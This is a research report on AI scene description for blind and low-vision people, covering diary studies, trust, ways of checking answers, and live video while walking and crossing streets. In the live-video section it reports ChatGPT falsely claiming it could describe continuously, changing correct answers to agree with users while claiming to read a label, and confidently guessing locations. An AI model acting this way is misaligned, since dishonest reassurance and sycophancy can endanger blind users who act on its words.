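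An online experiment with text suggests how persuasive a shared mistake can be. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country had the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one to three AI-written passages. Of the 16 people who first gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and then read two or three passages that all named Germany, 15 switched to Germany. When the passages disagreed but most named Germany, 11 of 16 switched. Some may have been reporting what the passages stated rather than what they believed, since the questions tested reading comprehension. The groups were small, and the participants were not selected for blindness.

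Lee and colleagues found that contradictions lowered people's opinion of the AI, as in the image study. After adjusting for factors such as how many passages were correct, they also found that contradictions improved comprehension among people who read two passages, but not clearly among those who read three. Some readers of three passages said they had followed the majority. Two conflicting passages leave no majority, so readers have to think about which is right. Showing counts such as "8 of 9" might also encourage people to follow the majority.

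A different kind of source is the best protection against a mistake that several models share. *Ten simple rules for non-visual, reproducible and accessible bioinformatics* (2026), a guide for scientists who work without sight, recommends comparing descriptions from several models and checking them against colleagues' assessments. On a street, map data can be used to check the description of a shop, but usually not that of a pedestrian signal. The summary could at least replace the heading "Agreements" with something like "All three models wrote this, but nobody has checked it".

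### The cost of reading more

Thirteen of the 15 participants said the list of nine descriptions was too much to process, especially with a screen reader, which reads one sentence after another. They had to remember what each description contained to notice a contradiction in the next. "List is way too much because you have to remember all of them," one man said.

Eleven participants ranked the summary first. The merged description usually came second, though three people found its detail overwhelming. The list had led people to flag four times as many claims as a single description, but the two had the same average rank (3.07, where 1 is best and 4 worst). The researchers did not report how long participants took with each format.

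Nine descriptions of each segment would add up to a lot of text for a planned walk. SceneScout's long descriptions average eight sentences, so nine of them would contain 72. Assuming 15 words a sentence and a speech rate of 300 words a minute, one segment of 30 to 40 metres would take over three and a half minutes to hear. The descriptions for a 400-metre walk would take more than half an hour, although the walk itself takes about five minutes. The summary would be much shorter, but someone who reads only the summary relies on the merging model having sorted every claim correctly.

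Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out trivial differences and prioritizing those that carry a risk. For a street, that might mean comparing answers only on crossings, steps and signals. Participants were most interested in using the prototype when a mistake could have serious consequences. In an open-ended session at the end, one woman uploaded a picture of a place she wanted to get through and asked for directions and distances. She also thought the tool would help her with street signs.

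Comparing descriptions is a promising way to catch misread signs, because the models tested by Cheng and colleagues differed a good deal in how often they misread them. If one model reads "Marne Street" and two read "Main Street", the user at least knows to check the name. Comparison is a poor way to catch errors in sidewalk width, since all four models in the Seoul study overestimated it.

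## A two-week diary study of everyday use

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks as they photographed whatever they wanted to know about, and then graded the model's responses. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, chose images that were likely to make models disagree.

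The researchers built an app, VisionPal, that works much like Seeing AI, Microsoft's app for blind people. Participants, who had all used such apps before, took a photo and GPT-4o described it in one sentence. They could then ask questions in a chat, and afterwards they got a short survey about where they were, what they had wanted to know, how satisfied they were and how much they trusted the information. They made 551 entries, 105 without a finished survey, and asked 626 questions in 375 of them. The researchers advised participants not to base any critical decision on the AI alone.

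The study ran from October to December 2024 and used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### Accurate descriptions, unreliable answers

The researchers graded the first descriptions by counting statements that nothing in the photo supported. A description with none scored 3, one with a single unsupported statement scored 2, and one with two or more scored 1. The average was 2.9, and 92 per cent of the descriptions scored 3. Descriptions lost points for false statements but not for omissions, and a one-sentence description has little room for false statements.

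The researchers first judged whether the photo contained enough information to answer each question. They decided that 549 of the 626 questions were answerable, and graded only the replies to those.

| Reply | Number | Share of 549 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly false | 43 | 7.8% |
| Entirely false | 79 | 14.4% |
| Abstention | 59 | 10.8% |
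| Question ignored, or technical failure | 22 | 4.0% |

Partly and entirely false replies together made up 22.2 per cent of the total. That total includes abstentions and failures, so the percentage understates the risk to someone who has just received an answer. Of the 468 replies that answered the question, 26 per cent contained something false.

These figures exclude the 77 questions that couldn't be answered from the photos. GPT-4o should have declined to answer them, but Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues observed that it still gave confident-sounding answers when text was unreadable. They don't report how often. The share of all 626 questions that got a false or unsupported answer therefore lies between 19 per cent, if GPT-4o never guessed on those 77, and 32 per cent, if it always did.

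### Why the questions were harder

Much of the gap arises because GPT-4o's first sentence could cover the large, obvious things and skip the rest, and participants then asked about what it had skipped. A model can correctly describe a packet of frozen food with instructions on the back but fail when the user asks how long to cook it, because answering requires reading small print.

Text and graphics were the most common subject, with 156 questions, and 34.6 per cent of the replies contained something false. GPT-4o abstained on another 28. When it did try to read something, it got at least part of it wrong 46 per cent of the time. The errors included a wrong address, wrong cooking times and wrong doses of medicine, such as 100 milligrams confused with 200. All of these errors are plausible. A false dose, for example, looks just like a real one. GPT-4o did much better on questions about visible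 qualities such as colour or shape, answering 77 per cent correctly.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest two further causes, which the study didn't test. Training may reward answers that people like over admissions of uncertainty, and models become less reliable as conversations grow longer. Conversation length can't explain much here, because participants asked fewer than two questions per conversation on average.

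The abstentions are poor evidence that GPT-4o could detect its own limits. Most abstentions about text happened because the model treated the content as private, which it did inconsistently. It read out one participant's letter in full, including details of his salary, but refused to read similar details on another participant's post.

Some participants used the chat to confirm a guess, such as whether there was orange juice in the picture. GPT-4o answered 68 per cent of these 104 questions correctly. Many were about details that the first sentence hadn't mentioned, so the figure doesn't measure how well the model double-checks a description. Still, a user who asks the model to confirm its first sentence may get an answer that is less reliable than the sentence, which is fairly reliable to begin with.

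StreetReaderAI answered correctly far more often, 86.3 per cent of the time, but it could use map data and its users seldom needed it to read anything. They asked about a sign in only 1.6 per cent of their messages, whereas 28 per cent of the graded questions in the diary study were about text or graphics.

### Signs, entrances and a crossing light

About two-thirds of the entries came from homes. Transit accounted for 10 per cent and leisure places such as parks and restaurants for 8 per cent. The researchers weighted these shares so that heavy users didn't dominate. Getting around was the main goal in only 2.5 per cent of entries.

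The outdoor questions were nevertheless similar to those people ask about street-level imagery. Participants asked what a sign said and where the entrance was to a station on BART, the San Francisco area's rail system. One tried the app on a crossing light, and another wanted to make sure he was at the right spot across the street. A man at an airport asked about the signs near a car park so he could direct a relative to the pick-up area. Another had left old furniture out for collection and, to find out whether it was gone, asked if there was a patch of dirt beside the sidewalk.

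The study gives no separate accuracy figure for outdoor photos, so the 22.2 per cent figure mostly reflects photos of groceries, letters and screens. Some of the failures would matter on a street too. Participants asked 21 questions about where something was, and about a third of the replies contained an error, often a wrong position relative to another object. In an office break room, GPT-4o could tell that a noticeboard held flyers and a map but couldn't read them from where the participant stood. A street sign across a junction poses the same difficulty. When a woman asked about a park sculpture that combined a rabbit, a duck and other animals, the model described something more ordinary, a jumping rabbit.

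Participants gave low trust ratings mainly when they discovered an error immediately, by acting on the answer or asking somebody. One man asked whether his cheese had blue mould and got the answer no, but a friend standing nearby could see the mould. Another participant got the wrong seat number on an aeroplane, which caused confusion during boarding, and gave the lowest satisfaction score. Someone reading a description of a street at home has nobody at the scene to correct it, and may rate a false description highly because nothing has contradicted it yet.

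### Did trust rise in line with accuracy?

The same group had run a similar study with an older kind of model. In *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*, Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues (2024) gave 16 people an app based on a Microsoft captioning model. The app wrote short captions and couldn't read text or answer questions.

| | Captioning model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
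| Entries analysed | 316 | 551 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 1.96 of 3 | 2.9 of 3 |
| Descriptions with full marks | 32% | 92% |
| Trust | 2.43 of 4 | 3.76 of 5 |
| Satisfaction | 2.76 of 5 | 4.13 of 5 |

Both accuracy scores use a three-point scale, but they measure different things. In the earlier study, graders judged how well a caption matched what a sighted person would perceive, so a vague caption could lose points even if nothing in it was false. "A room with a table" might earn a 2 under that rule and a 3 under the later one. GPT-4o is surely better than the old model, but the improvement is probably smaller than the scores suggest.

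Vagueness and omission can mislead people as well. One woman in the earlier study wanted a chapel to herself and concluded that it was empty because the caption didn't mention anyone. Under the later grading, that caption would have received full marks even if someone had been in the back row.

The trust scales differ in length. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues convert the newer rating to the older scale by stretching one to fit the other:

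(3.76 − 1) × 3/4 + 1 = 3.07

So trust rose from 2.43 to 3.07 out of 4. The conversion treats every step as equal, which is doubtful, because "somewhat" was the third answer on both scales but sits two-thirds of the way up the old one and halfway up the new one. The rise is also large when the answers are compared by their wording, which avoids this problem. Participants chose an answer above "somewhat" in 24 per cent of the earlier entries and 61 per cent of the later ones.

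That rise seems deserved for the first descriptions. But participants rated the whole exchange, including the chat. Only 26 of the 446 rated entries got one of the two lowest trust scores, although 122 answers contained something false. One conversation could contain several false answers, and some false answers were in entries that nobody rated. Even so, participants probably rated many exchanges with a false answer as at least "somewhat trustworthy".

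A better test is whether people trusted accurate information more than inaccurate information. In the earlier study they did, and the effect was strong. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues had the data for a similar test but don't report one, so it is unclear whether people could still tell the difference with GPT-4o. Telling the difference was easier with the old model. It described a church pew with some paper on it as a wood cabinet with a white device, and the woman who took the photo worked out that the device was probably a sheet of sermon notes. She gave the caption a fairly high trust score because she could correct it herself, which people can't do when a description gives the wrong dose.

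One VisionPal user gradually stopped cross-checking because the app had been right so often. Her trust is reasonable only for the kind of statement she has checked. In the study, 8.2 per cent of first descriptions contained a false statement, so ten in a row would have a 43 per cent chance of containing none (0.918^10), assuming that errors are independent. She would not learn from such a run that the chat is less reliable, with a quarter of its answers at least partly false.

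### How people check in daily life

Blind people have many ways of catching such errors. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 people about their methods in late 2023 for *Misfitting With AI* (2024). All of them used Seeing AI, and seven also used Be My AI, a GPT-4 feature in the Be My Eyes app.

Participants could often identify things by touch or hearing. One could tell a can of beans from a can of tomatoes by shaking it. Another participant's app identified an item as possibly an ice pop, but he could feel three corn cobs through the cellophane. A third rejected the colour the app gave for a shirt because he recognised the material.

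Other checks relied on what people already knew. Participants mentally corrected "dot corn" to "dot com" in web addresses without hesitation. In *Say It My Way* (2026), a diary study of 11 blind people using Be My AI, one participant heard that her bag of salad had expired in February 2024 and knew it couldn't be that old. A few others accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing-machine knobs, where they had little to compare the answer with.

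When the result mattered, people asked a sighted person. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* calls a human volunteer instead if the AI "is acting weird" about money or a document. Sometimes the AI was right. A school employee doubted a description that put a vending machine in the staff room, because he had never come across one in a staff room, but a colleague confirmed that it was there.

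People also compared apps, which didn't always help. When one man photographed a room, one app described an object as a clock and another described it as a hat, which left him unsure whether it was either. People could check an answer more decisively by acting on it when a mistake would be harmless. The school employee asked Be My AI for the extension number of his office phone, then dialled it and reached the school counsellor.

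Challenging the model's answers was less dependable. Be My AI described one participant's white cane as a hiking pole and kept that description when she asked whether it was a cane. In *Say It My Way*, it gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, then changed its answer when a man asked whether the label said $69.99. The second price is more believable, but it was unclear whether the model had reread the label or just repeated his suggestion.

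Many people test an app on things they know before relying on it elsewhere. Such tests made up 12 per cent of the entries in the earlier diary study, and one woman judged the captions largely by photographs of the neighbourhood where she had lived for six years. A participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study tried Be My AI in his regular bar, and it listed brands that he knew the bar didn't sell. He thought the model had seen one tequila, assumed that the bottle next to it was another, and made up the brand.

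It is harder to tell whether a model that is accurate in a familiar place will be accurate in an unfamiliar one. A participant who explored the touch map built by Liu and colleagues found that it matched his memory of a place, then asked, "can I count on this for a place I don't know?" That depends on which familiar place he checks. A model that reports a pedestrian signal at every downtown crossing by default will be right at any crossing that has one. He would learn more by checking a corner that he knows lacks something such corners usually have.

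### Checking a street from home

According to *More Than Just Access*, AI is least trustworthy when people have no other way to check it, which is often when they turn to it. A distant street that they know only from stored images is a clear example, because most everyday checks require being there.

| Check | In daily life | For a distant street |
|---|---|---|
| Touch and hearing | Shake the can | Not until arrival |
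| Another photo | Move the camera | Move to another panorama |
| Another app | Photograph the object again | Send it a screenshot |
| A sighted person | Ask whoever is nearby | Ask someone to look at the picture, or phone someone on the street |
| Acting on the answer | Dial the number | Make the trip |

When participants' photos in *Say It My Way* missed or blurred what they needed, sending more pictures solved the problem in 66 per cent of cases. Street-view users can't take another photo. They can turn round or move on to the next panorama, which may bring a bench into view, but they can't step onto the pavement, hold the camera up to a street sign or wait for a parked lorry to leave.

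A user can take a screenshot to get the picture into another app, and one participant in *Say It My Way* regularly used Be My AI on screenshots. This works best when the second app does a different job, because a second vision-language model may make the same error as the first. The same problem limits tools that compare descriptions automatically. In a discussion on AppleVis, a forum for blind users of Apple products, a guitarist described resetting a device through its menus. ChatGPT gave him vague directions and confused his device with another brand's, but a plain text-reading app read the screen correctly. Such an app might also show whether a sign reads "Main" or "Marne" if the letters are large enough in the picture, but it doesn't help with a pedestrian signal.

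If the question is about the photograph, asking a sighted person works almost as well from home as on the spot. A friend could look at the photograph of the crossing from the earlier examples and see at once that the pole carries only a traffic light for cars and that the pharmacy is on the right. But she couldn't tell whether the city has installed a signal since the camera car passed.

Another way to check a description is to ask somebody at the destination. Several of the people in Liu and colleagues' study already call ahead before visiting somewhere new, and one arranges for a person to meet him there. If the woman planning her walk called the pharmacy, she would learn about the flight of steps, which most descriptions left out. The staff probably also know whether the crossing outside has a pedestrian signal, though they may never have noticed whether it makes a sound. Calling has a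 big advantage over all the other checks on the list, because staff can describe the street as it is today. But it only works where there is somebody to call, so it is of little use for a junction between two car parks.

These calls take time and reduce the independence that people wanted from the tool. *An Answer-Shaped Object* (Charli-Jo, 2026), an essay by a blind accessibility specialist, started the AppleVis discussion. She argues that a blind person who asks about a view compares the answer with having no description at all, so even an imperfect answer is worth having. She likens such an answer to an estimate of a ship's position from its speed and direction, which is invaluable in open ocean and can be fatal in a harbour full of rocks. A commenter called Khomus replied that if he has to ask another person to verify what the AI tells him about a street sign, "I may as well just have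 another person around."

Both have a point, because whether to check a description depends on the sentence. If the model describes a bench outside a café that isn't there, a visitor loses very little by believing it, and checking every such detail would make the tool pointless. The pedestrian signal is worth confirming by phone, because she may choose her route by it.

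## Live video descriptions while walking and crossing streets

At the crossing, the woman from the earlier examples can check a description by touch and hearing, which she couldn't do at home. She can also point her phone at the street and ask an AI service about the live video. The video is current, unlike a stored panorama, but she may act on the answer within seconds.

In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) had eight people aged 18 to 72 try ChatGPT's Advanced Voice with Video. Six were blind and two had low vision. The feature, which OpenAI released in December 2024, lets users talk to ChatGPT while their phone streams live video to it. In two-hour sessions, participants tried up to nine tasks. Four involved objects such as spice bottles, and three were indoor tasks such as finding the stairs. The two outdoor tasks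 were to find a sheltered bench and to work out how to describe their location to an Uber driver. None of the tasks was to cross a street. Two researchers walked with each participant and stepped in when necessary.

The study reports examples rather than error rates. Since then, OpenAI has released newer models and Google has begun rolling out Guided Vision.

### Good answers when nothing moved

ChatGPT did well when the scene was still and the answer was in view. It identified which of three chocolate bars had the most cocoa. When glare hid a label, it told the participant to tilt the bar away from the light, and then it read the text. It also helped a woman with some usable vision find the entrance to a building. She couldn't make out the glass doors, so it directed her to a bright area, and she found the doors by following the light and listening for people coming in.

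Problems arose when people moved. All eight participants tried to get a running description, but none succeeded because ChatGPT spoke only when prompted. One man asked it to tell him when the label on a spice bottle came into view. It said it would, then stayed silent while he turned the bottle all the way round. A woman looking for an umbrella had to ask eighteen times whether ChatGPT could see it.

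Six participants asked ChatGPT whether it could describe things continuously, and it falsely assured them that it could. One of the six also asked it to tell her when there were obstacles in the way. Such an assurance is more dangerous than a wrong answer about a label, because someone who expects a warning will take silence to mean that the path is clear. If ChatGPT fails to mention an obstacle, that person hears no statement to doubt.

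ChatGPT's directions were mostly inaccurate or unclear. It told one woman that there was a staircase behind her when there was none. It told another, who was facing a wooden door, that the elevator should be behind it. It disclosed that it had assumed this from "typical building layouts" only when she asked how it knew. Outdoors, it told a participant to turn round and go back when she had already turned.

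It tended to agree with people. It correctly identified two spray bottles as ruby grapefruit, but when the participant asked whether they might be peppermint citrus, it changed its answer to that and claimed to have read it on the label. It also encouraged people with phrases like "You're almost there!" after sending them the wrong way. One participant worried about hearing that just before stepping off an edge.

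### How far a person walks before the answer arrives

Even a correct description can be wrong by the time the user hears it. At a walking speed of 1.2 metres a second, a delay of three seconds puts her

1.2 × 3 = 3.6 metres

past the place where the camera took the picture. If the model reports a pole two metres ahead, she has already reached it. If she has turned 90 degrees to the right in the meantime, the pharmacy that was on her right is now straight ahead.

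Speaking a 12-word sentence at 180 words a minute takes another four seconds, in which she walks a further 4.8 metres. By the end, she is 8.4 metres from where the picture was taken.

The three-second delay is an assumption. Chang and colleagues didn't time the answers, and one participant was pleased that there was no noticeable delay. But even with a one-second delay, she would walk 1.2 metres before hearing the answer. *Time-Aware Assistive Navigation* (Kuribayashi, Shangguan and Ohn-Bar, 2026) counts obstacles within one metre as within reach of a cane, so her cane could touch an obstacle before she hears the warning, which would then be of little use.

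Delay can also come from the way a service samples the video. In *Check Now, Can You See It?*, Zeidieh and Seo (2025), who are both blind, tested the live video features of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta's Ray-Ban glasses by looking for a building, a recycling bin and a particular bus on a university campus. The models sometimes described the scene from a few moments earlier, which suggests that they were working from occasional still frames.

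The two men got reliable results by telling the model in advance what they were looking for, then stopping, aiming the camera and saying "check now". Checking while walking was unreliable. Stopping removes the problem of distance but not of aim, because a phone shows only what is in front of it and the models offered little help with pointing it. One model confidently described an elevator as being behind some bins when it wasn't.

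A faster connection would therefore solve only part of the problem. *Sighted by Default* (2025) reached the same conclusion from a preliminary study with 15 blind and low-vision people, and lists honesty about uncertainty among the things a live assistant needs besides speed. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids, describes a test in which people reached for objects. In that test, a system running on local hardware was faster than a cloud vision-language model and less likely to give a wrong direction.

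### When to speak

Unlike a description of a photograph, a warning has to come at the right moment. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 761 videos, with 94 per cent of the footage coming from visually impaired people's own recordings. In one part, models answered questions about the video. In another, they had to give an accurate warning without being asked, while it would be useful.

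| Score | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 62.9 | 56.6 | 58.8 |
| Unprompted warnings, average | 21.9 | 19.2 | 21.3 |
| Obstacles | 18.9 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Crosswalks | 6.0 | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| Pedestrian lights | 8.7 | 13.3 | 28.7 |
| "Crossing to other side" | 47.5 | 41.3 | 48.8 |

A model may score low on warnings because it spoke too early or too late, even if it recognised the crosswalk. The test method also affects the scores. These three models can't start speaking without a prompt, so the researchers prompted them frame by frame. Kimi-VL, a small open model tested with a different procedure, scored 41.7 on crosswalks. The figures are less useful for ranking the models than as evidence that models can answer questions fairly well but still be poor at giving warnings without being asked.

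Kuribayashi and colleagues observed mobility guides, who teach blind people to travel, as they directed ten blind participants over video calls. The guides gave frequent, brief cues along the way, but their standard practice is to stay quiet at intersections so that the blind pedestrian can listen to the traffic. A model that talks during a crossing can therefore be dangerous even if everything it says is true.

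The researchers built a simulated city and generated about 67,000 short videos with instructions modelled on this practice. The correct output was silence in 79.1 per cent of the videos. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure here, because a model that never spoke would be right about when to speak nearly four times out of five. Existing models did badly even after training on these examples. They improved when they had to choose a reason, such as "obstacle in front" or "remain silent in junction", before writing the instruction. The models the researchers analysed still often confused left and right.

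### Asking a model whether it is safe to cross

In the most direct experiment, *Is it safe to cross?*, Hwang, Kwon and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4V to rate the safety of 55 scenes at crosswalks. OpenAI has long since replaced that model. A four-legged robot took the pictures with cameras facing forwards, left, right and down, while one of the researchers drove a car to create unsafe situations. Three researchers labelled each scene on a five-point scale from totally unsafe to totally safe, based on moving cars, traffic lights, the pedestrian signal and other people crossing.

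| What GPT-4V received | Correct ratings | Share of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain images | 14 | 25% |
| With step-by-step instructions | 9 | 16% |
| With boxes around objects | 18 | 33% |
| With objects outlined | 25 | 45% |
| With arrows showing movement | 25 | 45% |

Random guessing would score 20 per cent. With so few scenes, the differences between the rows are uncertain. The totals also don't show how often GPT-4V rated an unsafe crossing as safe, which is the error that could kill someone. The arrows addressed a real weakness, since a still image doesn't show whether a car is moving. In the two scenes Hwang and colleagues print, GPT-4V reported no approaching car from the plain images but reported one when given the arrows.

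The labels also have a weakness. The researchers' rules allowed a scene to count as safe if no moving car was visible, but at a real crossing, a car the cameras can't see could arrive before the pedestrian reaches the other side.

Suppose a road is 12 metres wide, so crossing takes ten seconds, and the model's answer is three seconds old when the pedestrian starts. "The road is clear" must then stay true for 13 seconds after the picture was taken. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 180 metres in that time if the driver doesn't slow down, so the model would need to see that far in each direction from which cars can come. A phone pointed across the street shows very little of the road in either direction. Even with the phone pointed along the road, a car 180 metres away would be about three pixels wide in a picture like the ones StreetReaderAI used.

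Models still make the same kinds of error in newer tests, which use narrower questions. *PAVE* (2026) compared a specially trained model with twelve general ones on video from blind people. When asked whether the way to an escalator was clear, nearly all the general models said yes, although a pedestrian was standing directly ahead. This is one of three examples chosen to illustrate the results, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. But it does show how the wording of a question can hide a false negative, because "Yes, it's clear" sounds like a positive finding but means that nobody is there. A model that misses people will give that answer, and so will one that tends to agree.

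Shortening an answer can also remove the reasons to doubt it. *OmniAcc* (2025) includes GPT-4o's reasoning for a wrong answer about whether an image contained a crosswalk. The reasoning described the image as blurred, which could make crosswalk markings hard to distinguish from other features, and reported no visible pedestrian signals or stop lines, but the final answer was "Yes". A live assistant that spoke only the final answer would be quick and suitably brief, but its user would not hear those reasons for doubt.

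### What providers and blind people's organisations advise

Be My Eyes' *Terms of Service* (2026) state, "Do not use Be My Eyes to cross the street." The company explains that there are too many variables for volunteers or AI to handle safely. It also forbids using the service in place of a cane or guide dog, or relying on Be My AI as the only basis for an action that could cause harm. The company considers Be My AI unsuitable for crossings even though it works from still images, without the complications of live video.

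When video mode started, Chang and colleagues saw an on-screen warning from OpenAI not to use it for live navigation or for decisions that could affect users' health or safety. The warning disappeared quickly and screen readers couldn't read it, so the study's blind participants were the users least likely to receive it, even though it applied to several of their tasks.

All of Meta's AI glasses can call a human volunteer instead, according to Meta's *How to call a volunteer using Be My Eyes on AI glasses*. Be My Eyes' rule about crossings also covers volunteers, so crossing on a volunteer's word isn't acceptable either.

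Organisations that serve blind people set similar limits. Guide Dogs NSW, an Australian charity, offers remote help from mobility specialists, who will not engage with a user during a road crossing because it could distract them. It recommends that users keep using their cane or dog throughout the call. Such organisations can still support the technology. *Partnership gifts Ray-Ban Meta Glasses to blind veterans in Detroit* (Lindblom, 2026) reports that the American Council of the Blind and a local agency gave 20 pairs of the glasses to veterans with vision loss. In comments collected by the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), most users of an AI description service were enthusiastic, but one wrote that they couldn't rely on it for crucial tasks.

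### Compared with what?

Whether live video is worth using despite the warnings depends partly on the alternatives, which have limits too. According to *Not an Obstacle for Dog, but a Hazard for Human* (2026), training a guide dog costs over $40,000, and only about 5 per cent of the people who could benefit have one. Professional remote help from Aira costs around $65 a month. Mike Buckley, then chief of Be My Eyes, told a podcast by Hadley, which supports people with vision loss, that the service's volunteers are free and handle over a million calls a year. He once helped a man lost in an Indian town by reading street signs to him. But a volunteer isn't always available, and some people would rather not ask a stranger.

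Other apps don't use sentences. Mobilio, from Harvard, guides people with beeps, which take much less time than speech. Azania (2026), in *Harvard smartphone app guides the blind faster, with fewer collisions*, reports that people using it with a cane arrived up to 13 per cent faster, and had 41 per cent fewer indoor collisions, than with a cane and Google Maps. Google Maps doesn't warn of obstacles, so fewer collisions were to be expected, and the result doesn't show whether Mobilio helps people cross roads.

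For someone looking for a bench or an entrance, the alternative to the model may be no information at all. A wrong answer costs a few minutes, and she can stop and ask again. One of Chang and colleagues' participants would still rather have nothing than be misled, but for most such errands a fallible answer seems worth having. (Some people will use it less than they might, since participants in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues were less inclined to talk to the AI in public.)

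Even without a model, a blind pedestrian at the kerb has her hearing, her training and her cane or dog. These aren't perfect, and Hwang and colleagues cite research showing that blind pedestrians face more risk and longer waits than sighted ones, particularly at complex places such as roundabouts. A model could in principle help, but much depends on how she uses it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the road is unsafe at half of the moments when she might ask. The model always recognises a safe road, but wrongly reports 10 per cent of the unsafe ones as clear. If she relies on the model alone, the share of its "clear" answers that are wrong is

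0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9 per cent

The same model, though deadly as a guide, is useful as a second opinion. Suppose she first listens until she believes the road is safe, is right 999 times out of 1,000, and crosses only if the model also describes it as safe. If its errors are independent of hers, the chance that the road is unsafe when she steps out falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000.

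The real benefit would be smaller. A quiet electric car coming from the side is easy to miss both by ear and with a camera pointed across the road, so her errors and the model's wouldn't be independent. The model's voice might also cover the sound of a car she would otherwise have heard. The benefit lasts only as long as she keeps listening first. For somebody who gradually stopped cross-checking, as one participant in the diary study did, the first calculation would apply instead of the second.
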